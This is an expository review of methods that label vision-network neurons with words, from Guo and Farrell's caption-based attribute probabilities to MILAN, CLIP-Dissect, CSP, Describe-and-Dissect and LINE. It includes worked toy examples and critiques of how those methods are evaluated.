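Here p(t|f) is the probability that attribute t describes what activates neuron f. The prior, p(t), is the weight an attribute has before anyone looks at the neuron, and p(f|t) measures how strongly the neuron's activity is associated with the attribute. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to one over all attributes.

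The network never receives phrases, so the method estimates p(f|t) from the images whose captions contain the phrase. The neuron's pooled activation on such an image stands for how likely the image is to activate it. Adding up these activations gives the working formula:

p(t|f) ∝ TF-IDF(t) · Σ_j φ(f(x_j^t))

The x_j^t are the images with attribute t, f(x) is the neuron's feature map and φ is the pooling step. The prior is TF-IDF, a weighting scheme from text search. TF (term frequency) counts how often a phrase occurs in one caption file. IDF (inverse document frequency) is the logarithm of the ratio of all files to files that contain the phrase, so it favours rare phrases. The weighting is meant to make "orange beak" count for more than "small bird", which is common and uninformative.

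A collection of three images is enough to show the calculation, if all attributes have the same prior:

| Image | Attributes | Pooled activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow head, short beak | 0.9 |
| 2 | yellow head, white breast | 0.8 |
| 3 | short beak, white breast | 0.1 |

The total for "yellow head" is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, for "short beak" 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, and for "white breast" 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Dividing each by their sum, 3.6, gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.28 and 0.25. "Yellow head" ranks first because both of its images activate the neuron, while the other two attributes also appear in the image that barely activates it.

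Several formulas in the final version have a product sign where there should be a sum. The derivation assigns a value of zero to every image that lacks the attribute, so a single such image would make the whole product zero, whereas it adds nothing to a sum. With a product, all three attributes in the toy case would score zero, since each is missing from one image. The text between the formulas uses the sum, as does the earlier version.

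### Shared activation and common attributes

In the first image, "short beak" receives the same full 0.9 as "yellow head", even if the feature map is high only on the crown. Guo and Farrell acknowledge this simplification, writing that when a feature map highlights the head, attributes of the head and beak should get more credit than those of the wings and feet. They expect the collection as a whole to correct the error, because an attribute that merely accompanies the right one will also appear in images where the neuron is inactive, as "short beak" does in the third image.

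The correction fails when two attributes always occur together. If images 1 and 2 both showed a yellow head and a short beak, and image 3 only a white breast, the first two attributes would each total 1.7 and the method could not tell them apart. This is a serious problem in a collection of bird species, because the 30 or so training photographs of each species show much the same combination of colours and parts. The number of independent comparisons is therefore closer to 200 than to 6,000. Annotating the location of each part would help, because the method could then give a part's attributes more credit when the feature map overlaps with that part. Guo and colleagues decided against this because it would limit the method to collections with such annotations.

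The formula also favours common attributes, because it sums over the images with attribute t without dividing by the number of those images. Strictly, p(f|t) should be the average activation over them, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just because it occurs in more images. Without IDF, if all three toy images also showed a black eye, that attribute would score 1.8 and rank above "yellow head", even though an attribute present in every image can't show what the neuron responds to selectively. IDF removes the attribute in this extreme case, because the logarithm of 3/3 is zero, but it only partly corrects the bias in ordinary cases. In a collection of 6,000 images, each with its own caption file, 1,000 might mention a black crown and 100 a yellow head. The black crown then has ten times as many terms in its sum, but IDF makes the yellow head's weight only 2.3 times as large. With equal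 term frequencies, the neuron would have to respond more than four times as strongly to the average yellow-headed bird as to the average black-crowned one for "yellow head" to rank higher.

The published results fit this pattern. "Black crown" is the most frequent attribute in the captions, and it is among the ten most probable attributes for 179 neurons, more than any other attribute. Four of the six example sentences in the earlier version mention a black crown. One of them explains a prediction of great grey shrike, though that species has a grey crown and a black mask. Some of the 179 neurons may well respond to black crowns, but a neuron that responded equally to every photograph would also tend to get common attributes.

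### From neurons to a sentence

To explain a prediction, the method combines the neurons' distributions, weighting each by the neuron's share in the class score. For image x and class c:

p(t|x,c) ∝ Σ_k p(t|f_k) p(f_k|x,c)

The importance p(f_k|x,c) is that share, which depends on the neuron's pooled activation and its weight for the class. Take a yellow warbler prediction to which the neuron from the toy case contributes 3.0 and another neuron 0.2. Their importances are 0.94 and 0.06. If the other neuron's distribution is 0.1 for "yellow head", 0 for "short beak" and 0.9 for "white breast", the combination is as follows:

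| Attribute | First neuron (0.94) | Second neuron (0.06) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow head | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| white breast | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| short beak | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The top attributes then go into the "This is a … because it has …" template. The published sentences use up to five attributes, after merging adjectives that describe the same noun. With two attributes, the toy sentence would be "This is a yellow warbler because it has yellow head, white breast". A yellow warbler's breast is actually yellow. "White breast" comes from the images used to label the neurons, and the formula doesn't check whether the bird in the photograph has one.

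Guo and Farrell chose a template over a language model because a second network could add errors of its own. They also stress that the sentence is supposed to reflect the network's reasons, which is a different goal from describing the bird accurately. So a false statement about the bird could still be true of the network, for example if the classifier had mistaken a shadow for a black throat. In the toy case, the false statement is an artefact of the labelling, but a reader couldn't tell this from the sentence alone.

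This scheme can't include reasons against a class, because a probability can't be negative and the template has only a "because". Guo and colleagues propose comparing the distributions for two classes, which might show that both favour a long beak but only one favours a green crown. The template does not include this comparison. They also describe whole classes, without reference to a particular image, by using the class weights alone as importances.

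In the earlier version, Guo and colleagues argue that neurons with mixed labels do little harm because other neurons resolve the ambiguity. Suppose one neuron responds to both blue and black heads, and another only to blue heads. If both are active, the head is probably blue. If only the first is active, they say, the head is more likely to be black. The formula handles the first case correctly. With equal importances, and the first neuron's probability divided evenly between the two colours, "blue head" gets 0.75 and "black head" 0.25. But when the second neuron is inactive, its term is zero, and each colour gets 0.5. Because the formula is a sum, an inactive neuron can't count as evidence against its label, so "black head" wins only if another neuron supports it.

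### Locating parts and finding images

The earlier version tests the labels by reversing the process, going from an attribute to its location in an image. It adds up the feature maps of all neurons, weighting each by the attribute's probability for that neuron. The resulting heat map should peak where the attribute is, for instance on the head for "yellow head". Guo and colleagues counted a peak as correct if its distance from the right part was at most a tenth of the object's size. The peak was correct in 12.2% of cases, compared with 3.1% for randomly chosen points and 8.5% for a heat map that weighted all neurons equally and so ignored the labels.

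The feature maps alone raise the figure by 5.4 percentage points over chance, probably because their values are high on the bird and low on the background. The labels add another 3.7 points, so they account for less than half of the improvement. They contain some information about which neuron goes with which part, but little of it shows up in this test. The test is also strict, because a tenth of the bird's size is less than one cell of the last feature map.

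A second test uses the labels to search for images. The method ranks the photographs by the probability that they contain a given attribute, and in three published examples, including "white eyebrow", the top results clearly show it. Over the whole test, the search found 30.9% of the images that had the attribute and correctly rejected 92.9% of those that didn't. The paper also gives an "accuracy" of 27.9%, which is probably the share of retrieved images that had the attribute. It can't be the share of all images sorted correctly, because that would have to lie between the other two figures. If this reading is right and the averages can be combined, about 8% of the images had the attribute, and the search found them at a little over three times the chance rate, which would be a real but modest effect.

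The last automatic check compares the generated sentences with the human captions using BLEU, a score for overlapping sequences of words that runs from 0 to 1. Sentences for correctly classified images scored 0.415 and those for misclassified images 0.381. Guo and colleagues expected this difference, reasoning that explanations of wrong predictions contain noisier features. But the captions describe the bird, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may have to name something the bird lacks, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad.

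### Three kinds of mistake

The most practical use the study proposes is debugging, where the sentence acts like a programming tool's error message. Both versions describe three patterns and illustrate each with one photograph.

In the first, the network mistook a tree sparrow for a chipping sparrow, and the explanation included "long tail". The two species differ in the stripe through the eye, which is reddish brown in the American tree sparrow and black in the chipping sparrow. The tree sparrow also has a spot on its breast and a two-coloured bill. Guo and Farrell conclude that the network wrongly treats the tail as a distinguishing feature, and they call failures of this kind the most common source of error in the collection. But the explanation supports only a weaker conclusion, since a long tail could have counted just as much towards "tree sparrow".

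The second case is a seaside sparrow that the network classified as a blue grosbeak. The explanation included a blue head and a blue crown, neither of which the sparrow has. The researchers think the poor quality of the photograph activated the neurons behind these attributes. The text is more informative here than a heat map would have been. Correcting the photograph's colours and running it again would be an easy way to test the diagnosis, but the study does not report doing so.

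In the third case the network was right. It classified a bird as a yellow warbler, and the explanation cited the bird's yellow crown and head. The collection listed the bird as a yellow-bellied flycatcher, but a bird expert agreed that it was a yellow warbler. Earlier research had found that about 4% of the species names in the collection are wrong, so any classifier trained on it will sometimes be marked wrong when it is right. The explanation gives a reader a reason to look at the photograph again, even if the network did not use exactly those attributes.

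### Ratings and preferences

For the final version, Guo and Farrell recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The raters saw a neuron's top-activating images, with the active regions highlighted, and its five most probable attributes. They selected the attributes present in most or all of the regions. In a separate task, they rated the five attributes in the explanation for a single image. The table gives the share of attributes the raters judged accurate.

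| | First attribute | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a neuron | 93.9% | 92.9% | 89.8% | 74.3% | 53.2% | 80.1% |
| For a prediction | 89.2% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 66.4% | 51.9% | 75.8% |

(The five figures for neurons actually average 80.8%.) The order of the attributes is informative, since raters accepted nearly all of the first ones and only about half of the fifth ones. The sentences also seem too long. A sentence with five attributes contains an average of 1.2 that raters did not accept, and one with only the first three would contain 0.4.

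These results are far better than the 12.2% from the heat-map test, although both concern attribute distributions from the same method. The raters had an easier task because they saw only top-activating images, and an attribute passed if it was visible anywhere in the highlighted regions. The heat-map test combined all the neurons and required a peak very close to the right point.

The ratings also lack a baseline. Raters chose only from the neuron's own five attributes, and common attributes tend to rank highly. Many birds have a black crown or a short beak, so raters would accept some of these common attributes for almost any set of photographs. Showing raters the same images with another neuron's attributes would have revealed how many they accept this way, but Guo and Farrell report no such control.

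The ratings of predictions are also weak evidence about the network because they test whether the words suit the bird. A person who had never seen the network could write five accurate attributes for each photograph and score close to 100%. Attributes for correctly classified images scored slightly higher than those for misclassified ones (76.3% against 73.8%). Guo and Farrell take this as a sign that the network learns better features for the images it gets right. As with the BLEU scores, one would expect some gap anyway, because an explanation of a wrong species name should mention that species' features.

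Guo and Farrell also asked people whether they found the sentences or a visualisation more helpful, and 41.5% chose the sentences. They state that ordinary users prefer visualisations, which they do not find surprising given how common these are. If the raters had only two options, the other 58.5% chose the visualisation, but the paper doesn't list the options or give the number of participants. With 50 participants, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the sentences might even have majority support, while with 500 it would be about 4. Guo and Farrell conclude that text can be a helpful alternative or complement to visualisation, which is about as much as the result allows. A preference also doesn't show that either group understood the network better.

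### Selective neurons and their removal

With a distribution for every neuron, Guo and Farrell could also ask whether better classifiers have more selective neurons. They measure selectivity by entropy:

H(f) = −Σ_t p(t|f) log p(t|f)

Entropy is low when a few attributes have most of the probability and high when many attributes share it, so low entropy means high selectivity. They compared three networks trained on the birds:

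| | Accuracy | Neurons in the last layer | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.2% | 512 | lowest |
| ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 2,048 | more highly selective neurons than ResNet-152 |
| ResNet-152 | 83.4% | 2,048 | between the other two |

The least accurate network has the least selective neurons, but of the other two, the more accurate one has less selective neurons. In ResNet-18, neurons were more selective after training than before, though selectivity did not rise steadily during training. Three networks are too few to establish a general link between selectivity and accuracy, especially since one has a quarter as many neurons as the others.

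The weaknesses of the labels also affect entropy. Suppose a neuron in the toy case were perfectly selective for yellow heads, with activations of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two yellow-headed birds and zero on the third. Its distribution over the three attributes would be 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24, and its entropy would be 95% of the maximum. The beaks and breasts in the same photographs would receive half of the probability, even though the neuron responds only to yellow heads. A neuron can therefore seem unselective because other attributes appear alongside the one it detects.

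The researchers next counted how many neurons had a given attribute among their ten most probable. "Black crown" appeared for 179 neurons, followed by "long neck" with 149. The larger networks covered more attributes than the smaller ones. During training, the number of attributes fell, while each appeared for more neurons. Size partly explains the difference between networks, since 512 neurons with ten attributes each can cover at most 5,120 of the 9,649 attributes. But it doesn't explain why ResNet-152 covered more than ResNet-50, which has the same number of neurons.

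Finally, Guo and Farrell removed the neurons of the last convolutional layer one at a time, without retraining, and counted how many test images the network still classified correctly. Most removals changed the count by no more than about five images in either direction (less than 0.1% of the test images). The largest losses came from removing some of the least selective neurons, and removing highly selective neurons was less likely to cause a loss. They had expected the opposite. They show the relationship in a scatter plot but give no coefficient for its strength.

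They hypothesize that selective neurons tend to be redundant. The most selective neuron had the attributes "yellow crown, black throat, black cheek patch", which many other neurons also have, so the network could do without it. They suggest that important neurons encode rare concepts that have no substitute. This is plausible, but the shared attributes are weak evidence of redundancy, because the method assigns common attributes to many neurons whether or not those neurons have the same function.

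A simpler explanation is the way they counted losses. Each species has about 29 test images, so a neuron that matters for only one species can account for at most about 29 lost answers, even if the network can no longer recognise that species at all. A neuron that contributes to many species can account for more. A total over all species therefore favours broadly active neurons. Five lost answers are negligible in a test set of 5,800 images, but if they all involved one species, they would affect about a sixth of its test images.

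## Labels written by language and image-text models

Guo and Farrell took their attributes from human-written captions of birds. Later methods use a model to choose or write the words for each neuron, based on the images that activate it. These methods don't require a list of annotated concepts or an annotated probing set. But if a neuron's images all show a yellow head and a short beak, identifying which one matters is as hard for a model as it was for Guo and Farrell's formula. The first of these methods used only the top-activating images. More recent ones also find or generate other images that can separate such properties.

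### A captioner trained on descriptions of neurons

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) treat labelling as a captioning problem. Their method, MILAN, represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask that marks where the feature map is in the top 1% of its values. A captioner then writes one description of what the marked regions have in common. Existing caption collections describe one whole photograph at a time, so the researchers collected new descriptions to train the captioner.

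The set covers about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. Four are AlexNet and ResNet-152 classifiers, two are image generators, and one is a vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network. For each neuron, three Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a one-sentence description for 8 cents, or about $4,800 for all 60,000 descriptions. Descriptions of the same neuron can differ a lot. For one AlexNet neuron, the three workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".

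Hernandez and colleagues train two models on these descriptions. The captioner passes each of the 15 images through a ResNet-101, pools the features inside the mask, and writes a description word by word from the results. It estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe the images E with the text d. The second model sees only text and estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron at all. MILAN chooses the description with the highest value of:

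score(d) = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the images. It measures how much more likely the description becomes given the images, so a phrase that people use for many different neurons scores low. The table compares two descriptions using invented probabilities. The last two columns give the score as a ratio, before taking the logarithm.

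| Description | Probability given the images | Probability for any neuron | Ratio with λ = 1 | Ratio with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.18 |
| yellow heads | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 120 | 0.27 |

An ordinary captioner would output "animals", the more probable text, while mutual information ranks "yellow heads" far higher. But the full penalty also discourages common words such as "the" and produces clumsy sentences, so Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and apply the score only to the 50 candidates returned by a beam search over the captioner's output. The penalty on generic descriptions is mild at this setting. A phrase a hundred times rarer than another gains only a factor of 2.5, and "animals" would win if the captioner gave "yellow heads" a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.06.

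To test MILAN, the researchers trained it on six of the networks and compared its labels for neurons in the seventh with the human descriptions. They used BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's representations of their words, so similar meanings raise the score even when the wording differs. The last column shows how well the human descriptions of the same neuron agreed with each other.

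| Network left out of training | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, objects | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN's labels are closer to the human descriptions than those descriptions are to one another, probably more because the labels use typical wording than because they describe the neurons better. Over all the tests on new neurons, MILAN's labels averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while the human descriptions averaged 4.5 words and used 4,600. A short, conventional phrase tends to be fairly close to most people's descriptions, even when those differ from each other.

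The formulas score near zero because the measure depends heavily on wording. Mu and Andreas found that formulas match a neuron's activity better than single names do, but a string of concepts joined by AND and NOT is unlike a sentence a person would write. The human annotators also saw only the 15 top-activating images, so a label that agrees with theirs may not fit the rest of the neuron's activity. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and look for stronger evidence in applications, such as finding and removing neurons that respond to written text.

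Some of MILAN's mistakes come from the limits of its training data. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that responds to brass instruments, among other things. When the training data doesn't cover a concept well, MILAN may give a vague label, such as "similar color patterns" for a neuron that people described as "sea life". In other cases it describes the surroundings instead of the marked region. It labelled one neuron "athletes", although the neuron's regions covered the crowd in pictures of sports events.

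### Matching activations to words with CLIP

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids training a captioner by using CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into vectors. CLIP learned from image-text pairs to give matching images and texts vectors that point in similar directions, so the inner product of the two vectors measures how well a text fits an image.

The method first computes the inner product of every probing image with every candidate word. The candidates are usually the 20,000 most common English words, but the user can supply any list. The method then records the neuron's pooled activation on every image and compares these activations with each word's inner products. The best-matching word becomes the label.

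The result depends heavily on how the method makes this comparison. Cosine similarity over all the images works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. The version that worked best, called SoftWPMI, is a relative of MILAN's score:

score(t,k) = Σ_x log[1 + p(x ∈ B_k)(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

Here p(t|x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to word t for image x, and B_k is the set of images that show what neuron k responds to. The exact boundary of this set is unknown, so each image has a probability of belonging to it. That probability falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the others. An image with zero probability contributes log 1 = 0, so it has no effect on the score. Because the other probabilities are below one, an image that doesn't fit a word lowers the word's score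 without ruling it out. If CLIP assigns a word zero probability for the hundredth image, the term is log 0.03, whereas a strict product over the set would be zero.

The second part of the formula penalises words that suit the top-activating images of many neurons in the layer. Guo and Farrell's method has no such penalty and gave many neurons the attribute "black crown". SoftWPMI would lower that attribute's score for all of those neurons, including any that really respond to black crowns.

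The method records activations for the whole probing set but uses only 100 images to choose each label. Oikarinen and Weng mostly use ImageNet's validation set together with Broden, over 110,000 images, so each label depends on less than 0.1% of them. They sampled images from wider ranges and found that the labels usually fit the top 0.1%, but many images from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things that were only loosely related to the label. Colour labels fit these wider ranges better than other labels did.

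CLIP can also supply words for things that the probing images don't contain. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct labels are known, using probing images without any dogs or birds. The method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection can't do this, because a concept that never appears in the images can't overlap with a neuron's activations. However, a person could not have checked the heron labels by looking at those pictures.

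The method's typical errors occur because CLIP judges whole photographs. The method ignores where in the image the neuron is active, and it tends to name an object when the neuron responds to one of the object's properties. It labelled a first-layer neuron that probably detects stripes "zebra". Another neuron responds to a white background, which the method missed. It labelled a neuron for the colour blue "underwater", but the people who described that neuron for MILAN's collection made the same mistake.

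### What top-activating images leave open

If a neuron's top-activating images all show a yellow head and a short beak, the images support three labels equally well. The neuron may respond to the head, to the beak, or only to the two together. The table shows what each label predicts for other birds.

| Test image | "Yellow head" | "Short beak" | "Yellow head with short beak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow head, short beak | active | active | active |
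| Grey head, short beak | inactive | active | inactive |
| Yellow head, long beak | active | inactive | inactive |

All the top-activating images belong in the first row, where the predictions are the same. A better captioner can't solve this problem, because the information is missing from its input. It still has to produce a label, so the choice depends on something other than the neuron. If the captioner assigns two descriptions equal probability, MILAN chooses the one that people use less often. In CLIP-Dissect, the label depends on which word CLIP associates more strongly with such photographs, and on how well each word fits the images of other neurons.

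Hernandez and colleagues open with the example of a neuron in a scene classifier that is active on grass near animals, but not on grass without animals. A captioner might well write "grass near animals", since the top-activating images show that. But checking that the neuron is inactive on grass without animals requires photographs of empty grass, which are not among the top-activating images if the description is true.

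### Similar images that do not activate the neuron

FALCON, which Kalibhat and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to include such images. It uses CLIP to list words for crops of the highly activating images and, separately, for similar-looking images that activate the neuron weakly. It then deletes every word on the first list that also appears on the second. For the neuron in the table, FALCON would delete "short beak" if a photograph of a grey-headed bird with a short beak activated the neuron weakly.

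*Contrastive Semantic Projection* points out that deletion completely removes even a word that is only partly relevant to the inactive images, which may make the remaining labels worse. FALCON also covers few neurons. Only about 20% met its criteria for being explainable, and its developers turned to groups of neurons that are active together. Oikarinen and Weng count 70% of the neurons in a ResNet-18 and 78% of those in a ResNet-50 as interpretable, using a cut-off on their own matching score. Because the criteria differ so much, these percentages are weak evidence of how many neurons have a simple meaning.

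The method in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, CSP for short, subtracts vectors instead of deleting words. For each of a neuron's 30 most activating images, it finds the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the neuron less than average. It then removes from the first image's vector the part that points in the same direction as the second:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

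Here φ gives an image's CLIP vector, scaled to length one. The activating image is x⁺, and its inactive counterpart is x⁻. The brackets stand for the inner product, and γ sets how much of the shared part to remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The method sums the resulting vectors, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron more, and picks the candidate label whose text vector best fits the sum.

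Suppose a neuron responds to cartons, but most of its images show cats sitting in them. In a simplified space with one axis for cartons and one for cats, such an image might have the vector (0.6, 0.8). The label "cat" then scores 0.8 and "carton" 0.6, so a method that uses only activating images chooses "cat". A similar image that doesn't activate the neuron might show a cat on a sofa, with the vector (0, 1). The inner product of the two vectors is 0.8, and with γ = 1 the subtraction leaves (0.6, 0), so "carton" now scores higher than "cat". With γ = 0.5 the result is (0.6, 0.4), and "carton" still scores higher.

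Real neurons show the same effect. For one feature of a CLIP model (a learned combination of neurons), almost every top-activating image contained a spider. Methods that do not use inactive images labelled the feature "spider" or "garden spider", but CSP labelled it "spider web". Images generated from the spider labels barely activated the feature, while those generated from "spider web" activated it strongly. One of the five most activating photographs showed a web with no spider. CSP labelled a ResNet-50 neuron "thatch palm", while an activation-only method labelled it "resort area", a place where such palms often grow.

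The subtraction can also remove part of the true concept. One feature responded to elephants, and the inactive images it was compared with showed other animals from the same habitat. With γ = 1, CSP removed what elephants share with other animals and returned "elephant tree", a plant, while with γ = 0.5 it returned "African elephant". The risk is greatest when all the images look alike. In a collection of close-up photographs of skin, the two sets of images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original, and small irrelevant differences can dominate it. The full version of CSP was the worst of the tested methods at choosing among the eight diagnoses in this collection. Close-up photographs of birds from related species could pose a similar problem.

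Inactive images also help a model write candidate labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* gives a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, one grid of nine activating images and one of nine inactive counterparts. It then prompts the model for three concepts that the first grid shares and the second lacks. Across 200 features, 529 of the 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 when the model received only the activating images. One feature's activating images showed women in various settings, and its inactive images mostly showed men. Labels written from the activating images alone described what the people were doing, while labels written from both grids consistently mentioned women.

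The search for inactive images looks for cases like the second row of the table. A grey-headed bird with a short beak that leaves the neuron inactive rules out "short beak", but "yellow head" and "yellow head with short beak" both remain possible. Choosing between them requires an image of a yellow-headed bird with a long beak. If the neuron is active on that image, the search won't select it, because it looks only for images with low activation. The search is also limited to photographs in the probing set, so if every short-beaked bird there has a yellow head, it can't find a grey-headed one.

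### Testing labels on generated images

An image generator can supply pictures that the probing set lacks. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, use one to choose between candidate labels. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, starts by adding crops of the most activating images to the probing set, so that the later steps can pick up small details as well as whole scenes. It then works as follows:

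1. An image-to-text model, BLIP, writes a caption for each of the neuron's top-activating images and crops.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads the captions and writes five candidate labels that summarise what most of them have in common.
3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, makes ten pictures for each candidate.
4. The classifier processes all 50 pictures, and the method ranks them by how strongly they activate the neuron. The candidate whose pictures rank highest generally wins.

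The last step orders the five candidates by the average squared rank of their five best pictures and gives them factors from 4 for the best down to 0 for the worst. It then multiplies each factor by the average similarity between the candidate's pictures and the original top-activating images. The second-place candidate can therefore win only if its average similarity is more than a third higher than that of the first.

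The generated pictures can reveal that a caption described something irrelevant. If BLIP mentions the spider in every photograph and GPT proposes both "spider" and "spider web", the neuron's response to the new pictures can favour "spider web". But the similarity factor favours "spider", because a picture of a spider on its web looks more like the original photographs than a picture of an empty web does. The test can also choose only among the five candidates, which probably won't include "spider web" if no caption mentions the web.

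Researchers disagree about how useful the crops are. Bai and colleagues say that FALCON relies too heavily on crops and misses concepts that involve the whole image, so they use crops alongside full images. *LINE* argues that even this mixture produces misleading fragments and overly broad labels such as "various perched creatures".

An agent can design its own tests. MAIA, which Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a multimodal language model tools and lets it choose how to use them. According to *LINE*, the tools can select example images, generate new ones and edit existing ones. Editing is especially useful for separating properties that occur together. An agent could turn the head grey in a photograph of a yellow-headed bird, leave the beak unchanged, and compare the neuron's activation before and after. It could then lengthen the beak while keeping the head yellow, which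 would fill in the last row of the table.

Although MAIA has an editing tool, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* counts it among the methods that depend almost entirely on highly activating images. The agent may not use the tool to test the most plausible alternative to its label. *LINE* also criticizes such systems as complex, hard to follow and reliant on very large models.

LINE itself replaces this freedom with a fixed loop. It starts from the 1,000 ImageNet class names and measures how strongly the neuron responds to 50 photographs of each class. The five best classes and five random ones go onto a scoreboard, with new scores based on generated pictures. Each round then has four steps:

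1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the scoreboard and a list of its earlier proposals, which it may not repeat, and proposes one new label.
2. An image generator makes five pictures of it, with varying camera angles and lighting.
3. The classifier processes the pictures.
4. The neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score and goes onto the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best labels, which has to pass the same test. The method then selects the label with the highest score.

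For one neuron, class names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" started near the top of the scoreboard. These led the language model towards physical exercise, and it eventually proposed "weightlifting". Pictures of weightlifting activated the neuron more than pictures of any class name did. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower, so "weightlifting" became the label. Testing only the class names would have produced the label "pool table". But "weightlifting" doesn't explain why pool tables activate the neuron. The scoreboard records that they do, so it may be more informative about the neuron than the label is.

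On average, the language model proposed the winning label for about a quarter of the neurons, and the rest kept an ImageNet class name from the starting list. The search can get stuck if the starting labels are poor. For a feature related to graduation clothing, none of the starting labels led toward the right concept, and the search never found it. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the language model may keep refining a label for one of them and overlook the others.

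Generated pictures can still include properties other than the one being tested. A prompt for a spider web may well produce a spider too, and a picture of a "yellow head" will usually include a beak. LINE's prompts vary the angle and lighting but don't control what else appears. A high activation on pictures of yellow-headed birds therefore rules out fewer explanations than a test with an edited photograph in which only the head has changed.

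### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Researchers disagree about whether these methods produce labels that are too specific or too generic. *LINE* describes MILAN's labels as too specific and says they miss broad concepts. Oikarinen and Weng say the labels are often too generic. For example, the version of MILAN trained only on ImageNet networks gave the label "vehicles" to a neuron that responds to buses.

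The scoring rules explain part of the pattern. MILAN's captioner describes what the activating images have in common, which rewards high recall on those images. "Vehicles" has full recall for a neuron that is active only on buses, and the procedure does not check whether cars and trains activate it too. Only the small penalty on common phrases favours "buses". LINE's score instead measures how strongly pictures of the concept activate the neuron, which is close to precision, and does not check what else activates it. If a neuron responds to all dogs but most strongly to terriers, "terrier" will score higher than "dog". The summary step is supposed to correct this, but a summary is chosen only if it has the highest average activation. A broader label covers weaker examples as well, so it will usually score lower. When the researchers extended the loop to 20 rounds, only about 4% of the final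 labels came from the summary step.

The table compares the sources of the words and the images that decide between them.

| Method | Where the words come from | Images that decide the label | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | A captioner trained on 60,000 human descriptions | 15 most activating, with masks | Vague, or wrong for unfamiliar concepts |
| CLIP-Dissect | A list that the user supplies | 100 most activating | An associated object, such as "zebra" for stripes |
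| FALCON | Words that CLIP matches to image crops | Highly activating, and similar ones with low activation | Loses words that partly fit both sets |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions that a language model summarises | Most activating, then 50 generated | Too broad, especially from crops |
| MAIA | A multimodal language model | Any that the agent selects, generates or edits | May leave rival labels untested |
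| CSP | A list, with optional additions from a vision-language model | 30 most activating and 30 similar inactive ones | Removes part of the true concept |
| LINE | ImageNet classes and a language model's proposals | Five generated for each label | One narrow cause among several |

Running times differ by orders of magnitude. CLIP-Dissect labelled nearly 4,000 neurons from five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes on one graphics processor. On the same hardware, MILAN took 56 minutes, Network Dissection over four hours and the search for logical formulas well over 14 hours. MILAN's time excludes collecting human descriptions, which only needs to be done once unless the networks or images are very different from those in the collection.

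Methods that generate images need a lot of computing for each new neuron. Describe-and-Dissect makes 50 images per neuron, or about 100,000 for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. LINE makes up to 105 per neuron because it also tests the ten starting labels and the summary, and image generation takes 88% of its computing time. A practical compromise would be to label every neuron with a faster method and generate images only for the neurons that matter most to the predictions in question.

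The default vocabularies are a more immediate obstacle for a bird classifier. CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000 common single words doesn't include "yellow head", and LINE's starting list names whole objects and animals. A user could give CLIP-Dissect the attributes from Guo and Farrell's captions without annotating anything. But the method would then rely on CLIP, without the feature map, to tell a yellow head from a yellow breast in the same photograph.

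## Whether a label predicts the neuron's response to new images

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 images, and two methods label it differently. One method labels it "dog", which fits 1,000 of the images, including all 100 that activate the neuron. The other labels it "dachshund", which fits 120 images, including 90 of the 100.

| Label | Images with the concept | Of these, images that activate the neuron | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
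|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.30 |
| dachshund | 120 | 90 | 90% | 75% | 0.82 |

Someone who used "dachshund" to predict which images activate the neuron would make 40 mistakes, missing 10 images and wrongly including 30. With "dog" they would make 900. But raters who see only top-activating images would score "dog" higher, because it fits all of those images and "dachshund" fits nine in ten. They never see the 900 dog images that don't activate the neuron. The 80.1% acceptance rate in Guo and Farrell's bird study comes from ratings of this kind.

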